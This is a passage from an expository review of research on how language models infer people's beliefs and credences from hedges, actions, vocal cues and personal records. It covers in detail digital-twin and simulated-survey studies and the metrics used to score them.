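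It is unclear whether leakage persists in the best current models when someone hedges. GPT-5's result suggests that it may have shrunk, but the moved-object task is simple because the character has either seen the move or not, while Ana's "possible" leaves far more room for the model's opinion. The model can instead translate the expression without seeing the statement, as Petridis and colleagues had it do. This blocks leakage, but it also hides the frequency and severity of the event, which affect what people mean.

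### Inferring beliefs from actions

People also reveal beliefs through what they do. If Ana moves her cake stall under an awning, that is some evidence that she expects rain. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) describes LaBToM, a system that combines such evidence with language about belief. (Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others think and want.) The system judges sentences about a character in a maze game who is trying to reach one of four gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and the keys are hidden in boxes.

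In one system, a small language model first translates a sentence such as "The player believes that box 3 may contain a red key" into a formula meaning that the player gives "there is a red key in box 3" a probability above a certain threshold. The threshold depends on the expression, such as 0.30 for "may", 0.70 for "likely" and 0.95 for "must". The system translated 91% of 125 test sentences into the correct formula or an equivalent one.

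For every combination of a goal and a starting belief, the system then calculates how probable the player's moves would be if the player were acting fairly sensibly. A player who needs a red key and walks away from box 3 probably thinks the key is somewhere else, so the system lowers the probability of beliefs that favour box 3. When the player opens a box and finds it empty, the system also updates the player's beliefs to rule out the key being there.

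Finally, it calculates how strongly the moves support the sentence over its negation, starting from even odds. Ying and colleagues compared these scores with ratings from nearly 200 people who had watched the same animations. The correlation was 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o's highest correlation was 0.52, when it was given images, a written account of the moves and examples of human ratings. It often gave high ratings to sentences that people thought quite improbable. Current models may well do better.

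Two simplified versions show which parts of the system matter. One assumed that the player already knew where every key was, and its correlation fell to 0.10. The other left out planning and assumed that the player simply moves closer to the gem, and its correlation was 0.40. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) described an earlier system that reached 0.92 on an easier problem, in which the player did know where everything was.

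The thresholds are a much less precise guide to what Ana's words mean than they seem. To keep the calculation manageable, the system builds each starting belief from three equal parts, so the player can think a key is in a given box with a probability of one third or two thirds, but never 0.8. Because no probability between two thirds and 1 can occur, the thresholds for "likely" (0.70) and "must" (0.95) have the same effect.

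Another difference is that LaBToM predicts what onlookers think the player believes, while an assistant has to infer what Ana herself believes. Onlookers can be wrong about Ana's beliefs, but the player is an animation and has no beliefs to check their judgments against. Ana's goals are also harder to list. The player wants one of four gems, whereas Ana might move her stall because she expects rain, wants shade or has a friend at the next table.

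### Whole conversations

In a more realistic test, Sicilia and Alikhani gave eight models ordinary conversations and asked how sure one of the speakers was. The conversations came from three collections, which covered negotiations over camping supplies, video calls between strangers, and hotel and restaurant bookings.

The models' raw estimates were poor, with an average error of 44.9 percentage points. Sicilia and Alikhani then used 100 examples to fit a straight line that converts a model's estimates into better ones, and this halved the error to 22.2 points. Most of that improvement came from moving the estimates into the right general range. A better measure of whether the models could tell speakers apart is the share of variance explained, which shows how much they improve on giving everyone the same number. It averaged 1.5%, and the best result was about 7%. (With eight times as many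 examples, the best rose to 12.5%.)

The targets weren't probabilities that the speakers had stated. After the video calls, for example, people rated how much they liked each other on a 7-point scale. Sicilia and Alikhani converted each rating into a probability that the person liked their partner "more than would occur by chance", based on the ratings in the data. This gives a number between 0 and 1, but it measures how strong a feeling is compared with other people's. Someone can be completely certain that they like their partner a moderate amount. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about credences, whichever way it comes out. (Surveys that ask people for numerical probabilities provide a more direct test.)

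The models explained 4.2% of the variance on average in the booking conversations, 2.0% in the negotiations and 0.5% in the calls between strangers. Sicilia and Alikhani suggest that people making a booking have every reason to be open about what they want, while negotiators hide their aims and strangers are polite. Another possible reason is that the satisfaction ratings in the booking data came from crowdworkers who had read the conversation, not from the customer, and models may be better at predicting how a speaker comes across than what the speaker thinks.

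People find this hard too. In the video calls, human guesses explained only 2.7% of the variance after the same rescaling, though their average error was lower, at 17.7 points. A short conversation with a stranger may not reveal much about what they privately think. Ana's assistant has years of messages, so it may have more information, but this experiment doesn't test that.

### What a voice adds

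If Ana leaves a voice message, the assistant can also use how she sounds. *From Delays to Densities* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) summarises the research. Confident speakers tend to talk faster and louder, with fewer and shorter pauses, and to lower their pitch at the end of a sentence. People more often end on a rising pitch when they are unsure. Studies disagree on whether confident speakers use a lower or higher pitch overall.

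The assistant can include such cues in the earlier calculation. Suppose Ana hesitates before saying "likely", and the chance that she would do so is 0.6 if her credence is 0.5, 0.4 if it is 0.7, and 0.2 if it is 0.9. If hesitation and word choice are independent given her credence, the assistant multiplies their chances for each credence, and its estimate falls from 0.72 to 0.67. But if Ana hesitates before most words however sure she is, the three chances are equal and the estimate stays at 0.72, so the assistant needs to know how she normally talks.

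It's also unclear whether a person's hesitation is about the event or about their estimate of its probability. Ana may say "it's about 70%" firmly because she has studied the forecast, or haltingly because she is guessing, but her best estimate is the same. In the second case her belief is probably vaguer, so the hesitation should widen the range the assistant reports without necessarily moving it towards 50%. Many of the studies that Stokes and colleagues cite asked people trivia questions, where doubting an answer amounts to having a low credence in it, whereas someone making a forecast can think an event is likely and still be unsure how likely.

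People can sound more or less sure than they feel. Pon-Barry and Shieber (2011), in *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech*, found strong mismatches between speakers' own reports of certainty and other people's perceptions, according to Cheng, İnan and colleagues (2024) in *Learning Multimodal Cues of Children's Uncertainty*. Cheng and colleagues also cite an earlier system that detected uncertainty from the sound of speech with 75% accuracy. If listeners supply the labels for such a system, it learns to match their judgments, including the mistaken ones, and its accuracy measures how well it does so.

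For their own study, Cheng and colleagues filmed 68 children aged four and five who were judging which of two groups of dots was larger. Most clips contained no speech, but annotators could still mark signs of uncertainty, such as delays and raised or scrunched eyebrows. They saw more uncertainty on harder questions. However, the labels are adults' impressions, because nobody asked the children how sure they were.

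Recent audio systems recover some of this information, but only coarsely. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (Martins, Pisaia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses sound and transcript to detect whether a person in a video shows ambivalence or hesitancy. The system divides the recording into five-second stretches and measures pauses, speech rate, pitch and loudness alongside hedges in the text. On 525 test videos, it scored 0.722 out of 1 on a measure that averages performance on the "yes" and "no" cases. A simpler version without the specially designed features scored 0.705, so those features helped only a little. The system gives a single yes or no for the whole video. Ambivalence also includes wanting and not wanting something at the same time, which is different from being unsure whether it will happen.

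Another system, *PRISM* (2026), calculates a "certainty score" between 0 and 1 from speaking rate, pauses and disfluencies. The score is a rule of thumb that its designers chose for a system meant to respond with empathy, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that the speaker is 70% sure.

A transcript omits most of these cues, usually including the length of a pause and the rise at the end of a sentence. Fillers such as "um" may remain, but Martins and colleagues warn that counts of them can be unreliable in automatic transcripts. An assistant with access to the recording should therefore use it, and treat what it hears as a reason to ask a follow-up question.

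The same cues also matter when the assistant speaks for Ana. Stokes and colleagues report that these cues influence listeners in synthetic speech just as they do in human speech. If the assistant tells the organisers "Ana thinks rain is likely" in a brisk, even voice, she may seem surer than she is.

### What people leave out

Even a complete record of what Ana writes and says wouldn't fully show what she believes, because people choose their words for other reasons too. They hedge to be polite, especially with someone of higher status. Someone who says "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" may have no doubt that you did. Ana may tell the chair of the committee that there could perhaps be a little rain, and tell her sister that it's going to pour. If an assistant averages the two messages, the result won't match her belief. The assistant should learn how she talks to each of them,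 and probably give more weight to what she tells her sister.

People also hedge to protect themselves. Ulmer and colleagues point out that a firm statement invites more scrutiny if it proves wrong, while a hedged one helps the speaker keep their credibility. Others overstate their confidence to persuade people. If Ana wants a tent for her cakes whatever the weather, she has a reason to tell the organisers that rain is practically certain. Her message is then poor evidence of her credence, though it is good evidence of what she wants. Notes she wrote for herself would be a better guide to her credence.

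Irony can reverse a statement's meaning. "Oh, it'll *definitely* stay dry" may mean that Ana expects a downpour. *ProSarc* (2026) cites research in which sarcastic speech was lower in pitch, slower and louder than sincere speech, but a written message has none of these cues. Even in a recording they are ambiguous, because slow speech can also signal doubt and loud speech can also signal confidence.

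People never write down most of their beliefs. Ana has written nothing about the chance that strong wind will close the fair. She may think it too unlikely to mention, she may never have considered it, or she may have discussed it over the phone. A model could still produce a plausible number for her, but it would be based on people in general. The assistant should tell the organisers that it has nothing from Ana about the wind, and offer to ask her.

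## How closely do simulated respondents match the individuals they copy?

If Ana has never written about a question, her assistant can only predict what she would say. Researchers test such predictions with simulated respondents. They describe a real person to a model, ask both the same questions and compare the answers.

Early work compared groups of simulated and real respondents. Argyle and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 answer questions from a US political survey in the role of people who had taken it. According to Ahn and colleagues, the resulting paper, *Out of One, Many*, reported that the model could reproduce the distribution of answers within demographic groups, and called the results "silicon samples". This kind of match doesn't depend on which respondent gave which answer.

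### What "85% as accurate" means

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to copy individuals using interviews. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours about their life, work, health and political views. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers Americans' attitudes, behaviour and backgrounds, took a personality test and played some economic games. Two weeks later, they repeated the survey, test and games. To simulate each participant, the researchers put the whole interview transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

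On the General Social Survey, the model chose the same answer as the person 68.85% of the time, while participants repeated their own answers from two weeks earlier 81.25% of the time. The well-known "85%" is the first figure divided by the second, not the share of answers the model got right.

Dividing by people's own consistency makes sense, because no model can be expected to predict an answer that the person wouldn't repeat. But the resulting score can exceed 100%. Suppose Ana answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two of her answers will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that always answers "yes" will match her answer 80% of the time, so its score is 0.80/0.68, or about 118%.

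The ratio also doesn't show how well a model could do without any information about the person. Park and colleagues include that comparison in a 2026 revision of the paper, which has a new title and uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. They also removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions.

| Prediction | Same answer as the person |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
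| Model given demographics | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75% by the original method, so much of the 85% requires no knowledge of the individual. But the interview closes about half of the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency, and the interview and survey answers together close about two thirds of it.

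Some of this gain comes from questions about people's circumstances. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Good inferences like this about someone's life don't show that the model can work out what they believe.

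The newer model was more accurate than GPT-4o, which Park and colleagues had used earlier. With the interview, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 69.4% on the revised set of questions. With demographics alone, it rose slightly more, from 56.2% to 60.4%. So the newer model is probably better mainly at predicting how people with given demographics answer, and only a little better at using what a particular person said.

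### Twins of 2,058 people

Park and colleagues haven't released their interviews publicly, so much of the later research uses Twin-2K-500, a dataset described in *Database Report* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025). For this dataset, 2,058 people in the US answered more than 500 questions in four rounds of surveys in early 2025, spending about two and a half hours each in total. More than half of the questions came from personality tests. Others covered demographics, reasoning ability, attitudes to risk and money, classic experiments on biases in judgment, and whether the person would buy various products. The fourth round repeated 88 questions from the earlier rounds.

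To build a digital twin, the researchers gave a model one person's answers to the other questions and asked it to predict the 88. They scored most answers by how far they were from the person's own, as a share of the whole scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, for example, predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 83%. (For questions with two options, a prediction was simply right or wrong.)

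The twins averaged 71.7%, about 88% of the 81.7% scored by people's own repeated answers. Random answers scored 59.2%, because even a random answer is often fairly close to the person's actual one, though the 88% figure seems similar to the result from the interviews.

On some questions, the twins' answers differed greatly from those of the people they copied. When Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries are in the United Nations, 98.8% of twins gave the correct answer, 54, compared with about 10% of people. Another question described a vaccine that has a 5% chance of killing the patient but prevents a flu that has a 10% chance of doing so. About 45% of people refused it, but only 4% of twins did. In both cases, the twins answered as a well-informed, calculating person might, unlike many of the real people.

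### Nineteen new studies

Questions from famous experiments are a poor test if the model's training data included the results. Peng, Gui and colleagues therefore invited people from the same group back for 19 further studies, many with new material, and reported the results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). The team included most of the people who built the original twins. The studies covered 164 outcomes on topics such as privacy, hiring algorithms, luxury goods and sharing misinformation, and 1,784 people took part in at least one.

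| What the model had about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy again measures how close each twin's answers were to the person's. Adding hundreds of a person's answers to their demographics raised accuracy by only 0.002, which could easily be due to chance. The correlation measures whether the twins who gave higher answers to a question were copies of the people who gave higher answers. The full description raised the correlation to 0.20, which is still low.

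Correlation can improve without accuracy improving, because it measures only how well a model captures the differences between people. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives as 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might answer 3 for both. Given all the available information about them, it might answer 3 and 5, which puts them in the right order, but each answer is still off by one point.

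Peng and colleagues identify five ways in which the twins distort people's answers. The most basic is that the twins are too alike. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answers differed from the person's by 0.252 on average, but from those the same model gave with no description by only 0.175. The twins also stereotype people, as their answers were even closer, at 0.132, to those of a model given only demographics. They represent some groups less accurately than others. They have ideological leanings, including trusting other people more and accepting hiring algorithms more than their human counterparts do. Finally, they are "hyper-rational", as with the African countries and the vaccine.

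In their revision, Park and colleagues respond to these findings and confirm that simulations built from demographics behave this way. These simulations matched the model's generic answers 75% of the time and the person's answers only 61% of the time. Simulations built from interviews and survey answers matched the generic answers 64% of the time and the person's 73% of the time. These results suggest that sufficiently detailed descriptions can reduce the sameness.

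But hyper-rationality didn't shrink. In the economic games, where participants made choices for real money, none of the simulations predicted people's choices better than the average choice did. The simulation with the richest description had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for the average. (Three of the paper's authors have since cofounded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, though the study's design and initial analyses came earlier.)

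Other models have produced similar results on Twin-2K-500. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested six models, including several versions of DeepSeek, and found accuracies between 67.8% and 72.0%. Most correlations for individual questions were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks the correlations were within the range expected from random answers.

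### Splitting an answer into its parts

A correlation of 0.20 could be low because the models miss a lot about people, or because people's answers are too erratic to predict. Ahn and colleagues separate these explanations by further splitting each person's deviation from the item mean.

Ana's 70% for rain is 30 points above the organisers' average. Suppose those 30 points break down like this:

- 4 points because Ana gives slightly higher numbers than other people on most questions
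- 20 points because she has a particular view about rain
- 6 points because of something about that day, such as a dark cloud outside the window.

The 4 and the 20 are the stable part of Ana's deviation, which would appear again if someone repeated the question. The 6 is noise that a model has no way to predict. To represent Ana well, a model would mainly need to find the 20.

Nobody can tell from a single answer how much of it is noise, but repeated answers from many people make it possible to estimate the typical proportions. If the noise on one occasion is unrelated to the noise on the next, then any agreement between people's deviations on the two occasions must come from the stable signal. Write S for the variance of the stable signal (a measure of how much it differs between people) and N for the variance of the noise. The correlation between the two sets of deviations is then

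S / (S + N).

Ahn and colleagues calculated this for 49 of the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500, which people answered twice, about four weeks apart. The correlation was 0.612, so about 61.2% of the variance in deviations was stable and the rest was noise. This stable share is the retest ceiling, the largest share of the variance that any predictor could explain.

People's views on particular questions account for 54.8 of the 61.2 percentage points that are stable, and their general tendency to answer high or low accounts for the other 6.4. A model that learned exactly how high Ana tends to answer, but not her views on particular questions, would therefore miss most of what distinguishes her from other people.

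The ceiling is best treated as approximate. If people remembered their earlier answers and repeated them to be consistent, their views would seem more stable than they are. But if someone really changed their mind during the four weeks, the calculation counts the change as noise.

### How much of the person do models recover?

The digital twins explained 5.28% of the variance in deviations, or about 9% of what was possible. They recovered about a third of people's general tendencies but only about 10% of their question-specific views. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of those views, rather than 100%, because the earlier answers also contain noise. The model therefore missed most of the question-specific views that could be recovered.

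Ahn and colleagues then compared models with a simple baseline that predicts the average of other people's answers to a question, using no information about the individual. They made this comparison for the twins, the 19 new studies, Argyle and colleagues' political survey and SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments.

| Dataset | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Variance in deviations the model explains |
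|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| The 19 studies | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Political survey | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The item mean was more accurate than the models in all four datasets. This can happen even though the models have some information about each person, because they are often wrong about the average. In the 19 studies, the model's average answer to a question differed from the human average by 8.6 points out of 100, and this error outweighed the accuracy gained from information about individuals.

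The comparison with the item mean shows that a high accuracy score is no evidence that a model has captured anything specific to Ana. But it may be an unfair comparison, because calculating the item mean requires other people's answers to the same question, which Ana's assistant usually won't have. If the organisers haven't told the assistant what they think about the rain, it can't use their average, and a model's guess may be the best estimate available.

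### Richer descriptions, other models and further training

More information about people did help. In the 19 studies, GPT-4.1 explained 0.10% of the variance in deviations with no description of the person, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with the full record. So about half of the result came from 14 demographic facts, and the answers to several hundred questions provided the rest. (What kind of information helps most is a separate question.)

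GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro did no better, explaining between 2.19% and 3.44% when given the full record. These models ran at their default settings, which add some randomness to the answers. GPT-4.1 scored 3.05% under the same conditions, so the differences between models are small. None of these models is as recent as the one in Park and colleagues' revision, and Ahn and colleagues didn't analyse the simulations built from interviews, so a current model with a long interview might recover considerably more.

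Further training on people's answers made the simulated respondents match individuals less closely. Besides the drop already described for the 19 studies, the recovery of question-specific views in Twin-2K-500 fell from 5.67 to 0.52 percentage points. The trained models also became worse at predicting which questions get high answers on average.

SocSci210 suggests one reason. After ordinary fine-tuning on 170 of its studies, a model explained 7.57% of the variance in deviations in those studies but only 0.73% in 40 studies it hadn't trained on. GPT-4o mini, without this training, explained 1.77% in the new studies. What the fine-tuned model had learned about people's answers to particular questions didn't carry over to other questions.

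Fine-tuning can also improve a model's score by making its predictions less specific to each person. Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on their participants' answers. It predicted choices in the economic games with an average error of 0.24, lower than any of the prompted simulations, but it did so by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone.

Ahn and colleagues tested whether people's records contain more information than the language models extract by using a much simpler method, ridge regression. For each question, it calculates how strongly each fact in the records is associated with higher or lower answers, keeping the weights small to reduce the influence of coincidences. It then uses those weights to predict the answers of people who weren't included in the calculation. Ridge regression explained 9.00% of the variance in deviations in the 19 studies and 15.35%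 in Twin-2K-500, compared with 4.44% and 5.28% for the language models.

Ridge regression has an advantage over the language models because it learns from other people's answers to the question. The comparison still shows that the records contain useful information that the language models don't turn into correct predictions, so a lack of detail in the personas can't fully explain the poor results.

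Ahn and colleagues' variances for Twin-2K-500 also let us convert these percentages into points on a scale from 0 to 100. The figures below give the typical miss (the square root of the average squared error) that someone would have if they knew the item mean for each question and combined it as well as possible with one more source of information.

| Information added to the item mean | Variance explained | Typical miss |
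|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 26.0 |
| The language model's prediction | 5.3% | 25.3 |
| Ridge regression on the person's record | 15.4% | 23.9 |
| The person's own earlier answer | 37.5% | 20.6 |
| The person's exact stable signal | 61.2% | 16.2 |

The language model reduces the typical error by less than one point, while asking the person once, a month earlier, reduces it by more than five. If Ana's assistant expects a question to come up, asking her in advance would work much better than predicting her answer from all its other information.

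### Why the headline figures are so different

One team reports that simulations are 85% as accurate as people, and another finds that simulations explain 5% of the variance. The teams studied different people and questions, but most of the apparent conflict comes from how they calculated their scores.

A simulated respondent can score well on accuracy without capturing how a person differs from others, because accuracy also gives credit for what people's answers have in common. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction of the Twin-2K-500 test, the language model reached 89.0% of people's own retest accuracy. Predicting the average answer to each question, which requires no knowledge of the individual, reached 92.6%.

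Correlations can also be high for this reason when researchers calculate them across questions. Suppose Ana gives a 90% chance that the fair will open on time, 70% that it will rain and 1% that it will snow. The organisers' average answers are 95%, 40% and 2%. These averages have a correlation of 0.92 with Ana's answers, even though they differ by 30 points from her unusual view on rain. Park and colleagues calculated correlations across questions in this way. Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people, one question at a time, so predicting the same answer for everyone would not produce a positive correlation. Zhang and Ma calculated both kinds for the same models and found that correlations across questions were medium to large, while most of those across people were below 0.30.

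Peng and colleagues' correlation of about 0.20 and Ahn and colleagues' 4.44% of variance explained indicate roughly the same performance. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, and 0.20 squared is 0.04, or 4%.

### A small signal from the right person

Digital twins' predictions do contain at least some information specific to the person they copy. Ahn and colleagues tested this by comparing each participant's answers with the predictions for someone else in the same study, reshuffling the pairs 10,000 times. The variance explained fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%, so nearly all of the original figure depended on matching each person with their own twin.

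The signal is also much stronger for some questions than for others. On ten Twin-2K-500 questions about support for various policies, the model recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 percentage points that came from stable question-specific views, or about a quarter. On 29 questions unrelated to the policies, it recovered 0.4 of 49.7, or less than 1%. In the political survey, GPT-3 explained 21% of the variance in ideology and 19% in party identification, but only 0.05% in patriotism.

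This makes sense if a model does well when the description contains something closely related to the question. The twins' descriptions included each person's political party and ideology, which are a good guide to their views on policy, but little that would help predict their answers to an experiment about coffee shops. Ana's assistant could likewise be fairly good at predicting her views on topics close to those she has written about, and nearly useless on others. The organisers couldn't tell from an overall score which kind of question they had asked.

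### From attitudes to credences

Most questions in these studies ask about people's preferences, choices or traits. Very few ask how likely they think something is, so the results don't directly measure how well a model can represent someone's probabilistic beliefs.

The figures could be quite different for credences. If all the organisers have seen the same forecast, they may give similar probabilities of rain, so even the item mean would be close to Ana's answer. Credences may also be less stable than attitudes, because a new forecast can change them overnight. That would make her earlier answer less useful and lower the retest ceiling.

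One set of questions in Twin-2K-500 comes closer. After asking people how much they supported each of the ten policies, Toubia and colleagues asked them to estimate what percentage of the public supported it. These estimates are beliefs about the world that can be right or wrong. They were less stable than people's own support, with 53% of the variance in deviations persisting, compared with 75% for support.

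The model recovered only 1.5 of the 33.9 percentage points that came from stable question-specific views in these estimates, or about 4%. For the same people and policies, it was much better at predicting what they wanted than what they thought other people wanted. The two sets of questions used different answer scales, which may explain some of the gap. An estimate of a percentage also isn't a credence. Ana might be very sure that 60% of the town supports the fair, or she might be guessing at that figure.

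A few of the questions asked directly for a probability. In one, people read a description of a man from a group in which either 30 or 70 out of 100 people were engineers, and estimated the chance that he was an engineer. Three of the six models that Zhang and Ma tested often gave the number from the question, 30 or 70, as the person's answer. That may be a sensible estimate, but it isn't based on anything about the person. An assistant that did the same would read a forecast of an 85% chance of rain and report that Ana thinks rain is 85% likely.

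## Which information about a person improves the prediction?

To learn more about Ana, her assistant could note her age and job, give her a personality test, look up her answers to related questions or read what she has written. How much each helps depends a good deal on the topic.

### Why one belief is evidence for another

People's beliefs tend to come in groups. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (Ma and Powell, 2025) describes several reasons for this. An ideology can connect separate topics, so US conservatives tend to favour strict limits on abortion and few limits on gun sales. People also pick up sets of views from family and friends. Other beliefs are connected by logic or cause and effect. For example, if Ana thinks heavy rain is 60% likely, she should think rain of any kind is at least 60% likely, though people's probabilities aren't always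 this consistent.

The correlation between two answers shows how well one predicts the other. Ma and Powell asked 376 US adults how far they agreed with 64 statements. Agreeing that the government should prioritise climate change had a correlation of 0.58 with agreeing that more guns are bad for society. The climate answer is therefore useful for predicting the gun answer, but it explains only 34% of the variance. Someone who knew the climate answer could predict the gun answer with a typical error about 19% smaller than if they guessed the average answer for everyone.

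GPT-4o seems to have learned many of these connections. Ma and Powell gave it an answer to one statement, asked it to predict the answer to another, and repeated this for every pair of statements. The correlations in its predictions closely followed those in people's answers, with a correlation of 0.80 between the two sets. The correlation was still 0.77 for pairs of statements with dissimilar meanings, so the model wasn't just matching similar sentences.

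However, the model's correlations clustered near −1 and 1, while the human ones ran from −0.65 to 0.76. Ma and Powell conclude that GPT-4o overestimates how strongly attitudes are connected. It may, but their method exaggerates the problem because it uses the model's single best guesses. For example, if the model guesses 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 when a person's answer to the other statement is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 0.89, even though the guesses barely change.

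### Background facts or earlier opinions?

*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) compared the value of a person's background and past opinions using records from Debate.org, a website where people took sides on topics from religion to chess. For each of 5,775 users with at least five recorded opinions, nine fairly small language models predicted whether the user agreed or disagreed with the statements in the newest fifth of those opinions. The models received the user's background, the older opinions, both or neither. To keep the test fair, the researchers removed older opinions that were nearly identical to a test statement.

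The scores below average the models' performance on "agree" and "disagree" cases, and guessing would score about 50.

| Topic | Nothing | Background | Earlier opinions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 50.5 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 57.8 |
| Religion | 50.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 | 65.7 |
| Politics | 50.1 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 58.5 |
| Sports | 46.4 | 48.4 | 52.3 | 51.8 |

Overall, background information and earlier opinions helped about equally, and having both was only slightly better. Background helped most with religion and politics, while earlier opinions helped more with sports. Malone and colleagues suggest that religious and political beliefs are closely tied to social identity, and that tastes in sport depend more on personal experience.

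But the background profiles included each user's declared political and religious ideology. If a profile says that someone is an atheist, predicting that they will disagree with "There is a god" doesn't require any information about how age or income shapes belief. The strong result for religion is therefore partly evidence that one stated belief predicts another.

A general label, such as a person's party, can also mislead. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated respondents follow their party's positions too closely, and that adding backstories weakens this pattern only by making their answers more random. The paper instead gives each simulated person stable leanings on particular issues. Because it draws those leanings at random, the method can make a simulated population more realistic without showing where Ana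 disagrees with her party.

### Personality tests and free text

Personality tests appear to add less than their length would suggest. They supplied more than half of the questions in Twin-2K-500, but the full record improved predictions only modestly over 14 demographic facts. In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) tested something similar with 18 questions about the world in general, such as whether everything happens for a reason. They used a predictor of opinions on medicine, science and risk that was trained on other people's answers. Adding a person's answers to the 18 questions improved its accuracy by 2.0 percentage points.

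How much free text helps depends on which subjects it covers. Park and colleagues' two-hour interviews clearly improved predictions compared with demographics alone, while the social media posts that Di Cursi and colleagues tested gave no consistent benefit. An interviewer can ask about every part of someone's life, whereas posts cover only what the person chose to write about. Ana's messages could be very informative about the fair but contain nothing on most other subjects.

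### How many answers are enough?

In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann used a large German household survey to test how prediction improves as a model receives more of a person's answers. They started with 38 demographic facts about each of 500 people, then added other answers in four equal steps, to a maximum of 728. Three language models predicted the same people's answers to 183 further questions.

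Going from demographics to the full record raised average accuracy (scored with partial credit for near misses) by 5.2 percentage points and the correlation across people by about 0.22. Most of the improvement came from the second and third steps. The last 182 answers added about one percentage point to accuracy and almost nothing to the correlation.

Kinzinger and Hartmann ordered the questions by how much people's answers varied, starting with the most varied. Adding questions in random order worked just as well. They conclude that the number of answers matters more than this way of choosing them, though they didn't test choosing answers for their relevance to the question being predicted.

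The best correlation was 0.59, roughly three times the 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found for digital twins. Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that the German answers are more informative about the individual than personality and reasoning tests are. The test questions were also very different. Only about 7 of the 183 concerned attitudes, values or personality, while many concerned migration, housing, work and income. A model can often infer someone's housing from their other circumstances, but this doesn't mean it can infer how likely they think it is to rain.

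The format of the record mattered about as much as the choice of model. The models' average accuracy ranged from 68.4% to 73.0%. Giving them the original questions and answers instead of a written summary raised accuracy by 0.8, 6.2 and 7.2 points, depending on the model. One person answered that a statement about getting annoyed "does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, but her answer was summarized only as not getting annoyed. A summary of Ana's messages could lose her credence in the same way, by turning "70% likely" into "expects rain".

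*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could predict 500 people's answers from 2023 in a long-running Dutch survey, given descriptions based on their answers before 2023. With no information about the person, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers exactly. Adding 34 background facts raised this to 50.7%, and a written profile based on earlier answers raised it to 52.1%.

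The researchers then searched each person's record for answers relevant to the new questions and added those to the prompt. This raised the figure to about 53%, whether the search matched words or meanings. The gain may be small partly because the model answered about 20 questions at a time with only about one retrieved answer per question, and those answers were chosen for the batch as a whole.

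In Jia and colleagues' study, the choice of model affected exact matches at least as much as adding information about earlier answers did, although they call the choice of model secondary. The best and worst of their three models differed by 2.4 to 3.1 points when given the same information about earlier answers, while adding that information to the background facts improved each model by 2.1 to 2.4 points.

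### Missing or unused?

The assistant needs more data about Ana if her record contains nothing relevant to the question, but more data may not help if the model is ignoring or misreading a clue already in the record.

To tell these cases apart, researchers can give the same record to a predictor trained on other people's answers to the question. If the predictor does much better than the language model, the record contained information that the model failed to use. If the predictor does no better, the information is probably missing from the record, although both methods could have failed to use it.

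Ma and Powell made this comparison with a random forest, which combines many decision trees that sort people by their other answers. Given eight of a person's answers to statements with similar meanings, GPT-4o predicted the person's exact answer 45.2% of the time. The random forest was right 49.6% of the time, and chance would give 29.4%. GPT-4o therefore achieved more than three quarters of the random forest's improvement over chance, so it used most of the information the forest could find.

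The gap can be larger when the model has to find the relevant answers itself. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) gave a small language model either seven demographic facts about a person or roughly 175 of that person's answers to a survey of Europeans aged 50 and over. Two of the answers the model had to predict were probabilities, so they test credences directly. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual answers.

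| What is the chance that you will... | Model with demographics | Model with about 175 answers | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| live to a certain age? | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| be working full-time after 63? | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

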